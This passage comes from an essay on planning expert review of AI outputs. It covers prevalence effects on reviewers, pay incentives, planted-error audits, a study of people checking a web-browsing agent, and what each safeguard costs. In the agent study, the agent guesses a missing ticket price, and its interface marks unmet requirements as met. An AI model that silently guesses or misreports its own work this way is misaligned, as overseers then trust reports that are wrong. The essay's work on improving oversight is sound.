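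Trained professionals show the same effect. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing. They missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the department had missed in normal work.

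The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so the frequency of cancer was not the only difference between the two settings. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated when the patients seemed real, which would have reduced the gap. The evidence also concerns images, and nobody knows whether the effect is as large when experts read legal memos or code.

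If something similar happens with AI outputs, an expert's accuracy in one stratum may not hold in another. An expert who spends a day on C finds an error in about every third output, while one who spends it on A may find none. The planner can reduce this difference by shuffling the strata into one queue and hiding the labels. With the 40/150/10 split, errors make up about 10% of the queue, and the expert no longer checks 40 outputs from A in a row with almost no errors among them.

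### Paying for attention

The economists Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon describe a related problem that arises even if the expert never tires. If AI outputs are nearly always right, an expert who approves everything looks almost as accurate as one who reads carefully. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* calls the result a "contracting paradox", in which the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises as AI improves. It may then be rational for an organisation to give up on oversight, or even to prefer a less reliable AI system because it keeps people engaged.

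Suppose that careful reading costs the expert $1 of effort per output and catches 80% of errors, while careless reading catches none. The organisation pays the expert a reward for every output that is right after the check. In A, where 1% of outputs are wrong, careful reading raises the chance of the reward by 0.8 percentage points, so the reward must be at least $125 to justify the effort. In B, where 10% are wrong, it must be at least $12.50. Nearly every output in A earns the reward, so the organisation would pay about $125 per output for $1 of effort.

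Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the cost of maintaining a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

Their solution is to plant tasks on which the AI assistant is deliberately wrong and pay experts a bonus for catching the errors. If 5% of the outputs are planted errors, a $25 bonus makes careful reading worthwhile whatever the AI's own error rate. An expert who catches 80% of the planted errors earns an expected bonus of only $1 per output (5% × 80% × $25).

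The planted tasks use up part of the budget, so Yin and colleagues also calculate how many to include. In one simple version, the best share is

(√(1 + x) − 1) / x,

where x is the square of the bonus divided by the fixed pay per task, in units where full effort costs half a unit. The share is a third if x is 3 and a quarter if x is 8. The best way to choose the other outputs is still the square-root rule for the judge's expected squared error.

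In simulations with survey and protein data, this design matched the precision of the alternatives with about 70–80% less budget. However, the researchers assumed a relationship between pay and effort and tested no real workers. Planting a quarter or a third of the tasks would probably be excessive for professionals who also care about their reputation or the people an error would hurt.

### What people see when they check an agent

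*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people verify the work of an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI, an interface that lists the agent's steps and shows screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Another participant believed from the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, but the cart contained two.

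The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised only 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They judged different tasks with each design, so these figures are only roughly comparable. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable.

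The last study added the list of requirements and assumptions to the original interface. Participants judged 37 of 48 answers correctly with the new version and 35 of 48 with the old one (77% and 73%), which isn't a meaningful difference. They found errors faster with the new version, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But when they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The researchers suspect that the higher confidence came from the green check marks beside requirements the agent had supposedly met. These appeared even where the agent's record was wrong.

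Half the answers in the last study were wrong, and participants knew their job was to judge them. In ordinary use, with fewer wrong answers and less time, they would probably miss a larger share of the errors. An assumed sensitivity of 80% may therefore be too high for long agent sessions.

Showing experts the automatic judge's score could have the same effect as the check marks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) mentions a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model why advice can help or hurt. The effect depends largely on how much the AI system adds to what the person already knows and how well the person combines the two.

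Showing experts the score isn't always harmful. In the Swedish mammography trial, radiologists who saw risk scores and marks on suspicious areas found more cancers. A planner who only wants to catch errors might reasonably show the score if a test confirms that it helps. Showing it is much riskier for estimation, because prediction correction relies on experts to reveal the judge's mistakes. If an expert copies a wrong verdict from the judge, the correction won't account for that mistake.

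### What the safeguards cost

Suppose the 200 checks represent 40 hours of work, or 12 minutes each. The table shows how many of them each safeguard would take if the planner adopted it alone:

| Safeguard | Checks lost | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 20 | Each planted error takes one check |
| Blind rereading of flagged outputs | 20 | Ten flagged outputs, mixed with ten that passed |
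| Verdict before judge score | 15 | One extra minute per check |
| Limit of ten outputs before a break | 8 | Five minutes per break |
| Full time for slow checks | 14 | Outputs in C take 30 minutes, and the sample is uniform |

Planted errors measure sensitivity directly, but 20 give only a rough figure. If the expert finds 16 of them, the 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 56% to 94%. Pooling three such batches would narrow it to about ten percentage points either way. Someone also has to make the errors, keep them out of the estimate and remove them before anyone uses the outputs. Planted errors don't measure false alarms, which is one reason to reread the flagged outputs.

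Planting errors can also improve detection. Airports already project images of weapons into real luggage scans to train and test their staff. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports letter-search experiments in which adding 50 planted targets to 250 ordinary displays reduced misses without noticeably increasing false alarms. The benefit was mostly limited to targets that looked like the planted ones. Planting only familiar kinds of error could therefore leave experts no better at finding new ones.

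Other results are less encouraging. Chen and Howe replaced the second reader with planted targets, keeping the total workload the same. Students found more of the real targets, but when these resembled tumours, false alarms almost tripled and the students' ability to tell targets from background did not convincingly improve. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier experiments in which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, and these also increased false alarms.

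To avert as much harm as the checks they replace, 20 planted errors would have to raise the expert's sensitivity from 80% to 89%. If planted errors made up a sixth of the queue, the rate Becker and colleagues used, sensitivity would have to reach 96%. It is therefore safer to plant a few errors to measure sensitivity, without relying on them to improve it. Reminding the expert what is at stake uses no checks, and Kunar and colleagues found that untrained participants missed fewer cancers after reading about the medical importance of the task.

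Blind review means that the expert doesn't see the judge's score, the stratum or another expert's verdict. Hiding these takes almost no time, but an expert who receives only flagged outputs can still tell that each one drew an objection, so the planner has to mix in some that passed. This lowers the precision of the rereading plan only slightly, to a standard error of 1.92 points, and the passed outputs reveal some of what the first expert missed. If experts need the judge's score to work through a long session, they can record a verdict first, then see the score and record any change separately.

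The case for short queues is weaker. People's attention often declines over time in laboratory tasks, but Kunar and colleagues cite evidence that this may not happen when professionals read real mammograms. A planner can scatter the planted errors through the queue and compare how many the experts find early and late. With only 20 planted errors per batch, this comparison will take many batches, so a modest limit on queue length is a reasonable precaution until then.

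Counting the budget in hours protects the time each check needs. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) calculates the workload by multiplying the number of outputs by the time each requires, and warns that reviews become superficial when the workload exceeds the hours available. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more patents, which are less likely to be valid. If a manager demands 240 checks in the same 40 hours, each gets 10 minutes instead of 12. If sensitivity then falls from 80% to 67%, the extra checks avert no additional harm. Fixing the number of hours and adjusting quotas for the time a check takes in each stratum removes the pressure to hurry through long outputs or replace them with short ones.
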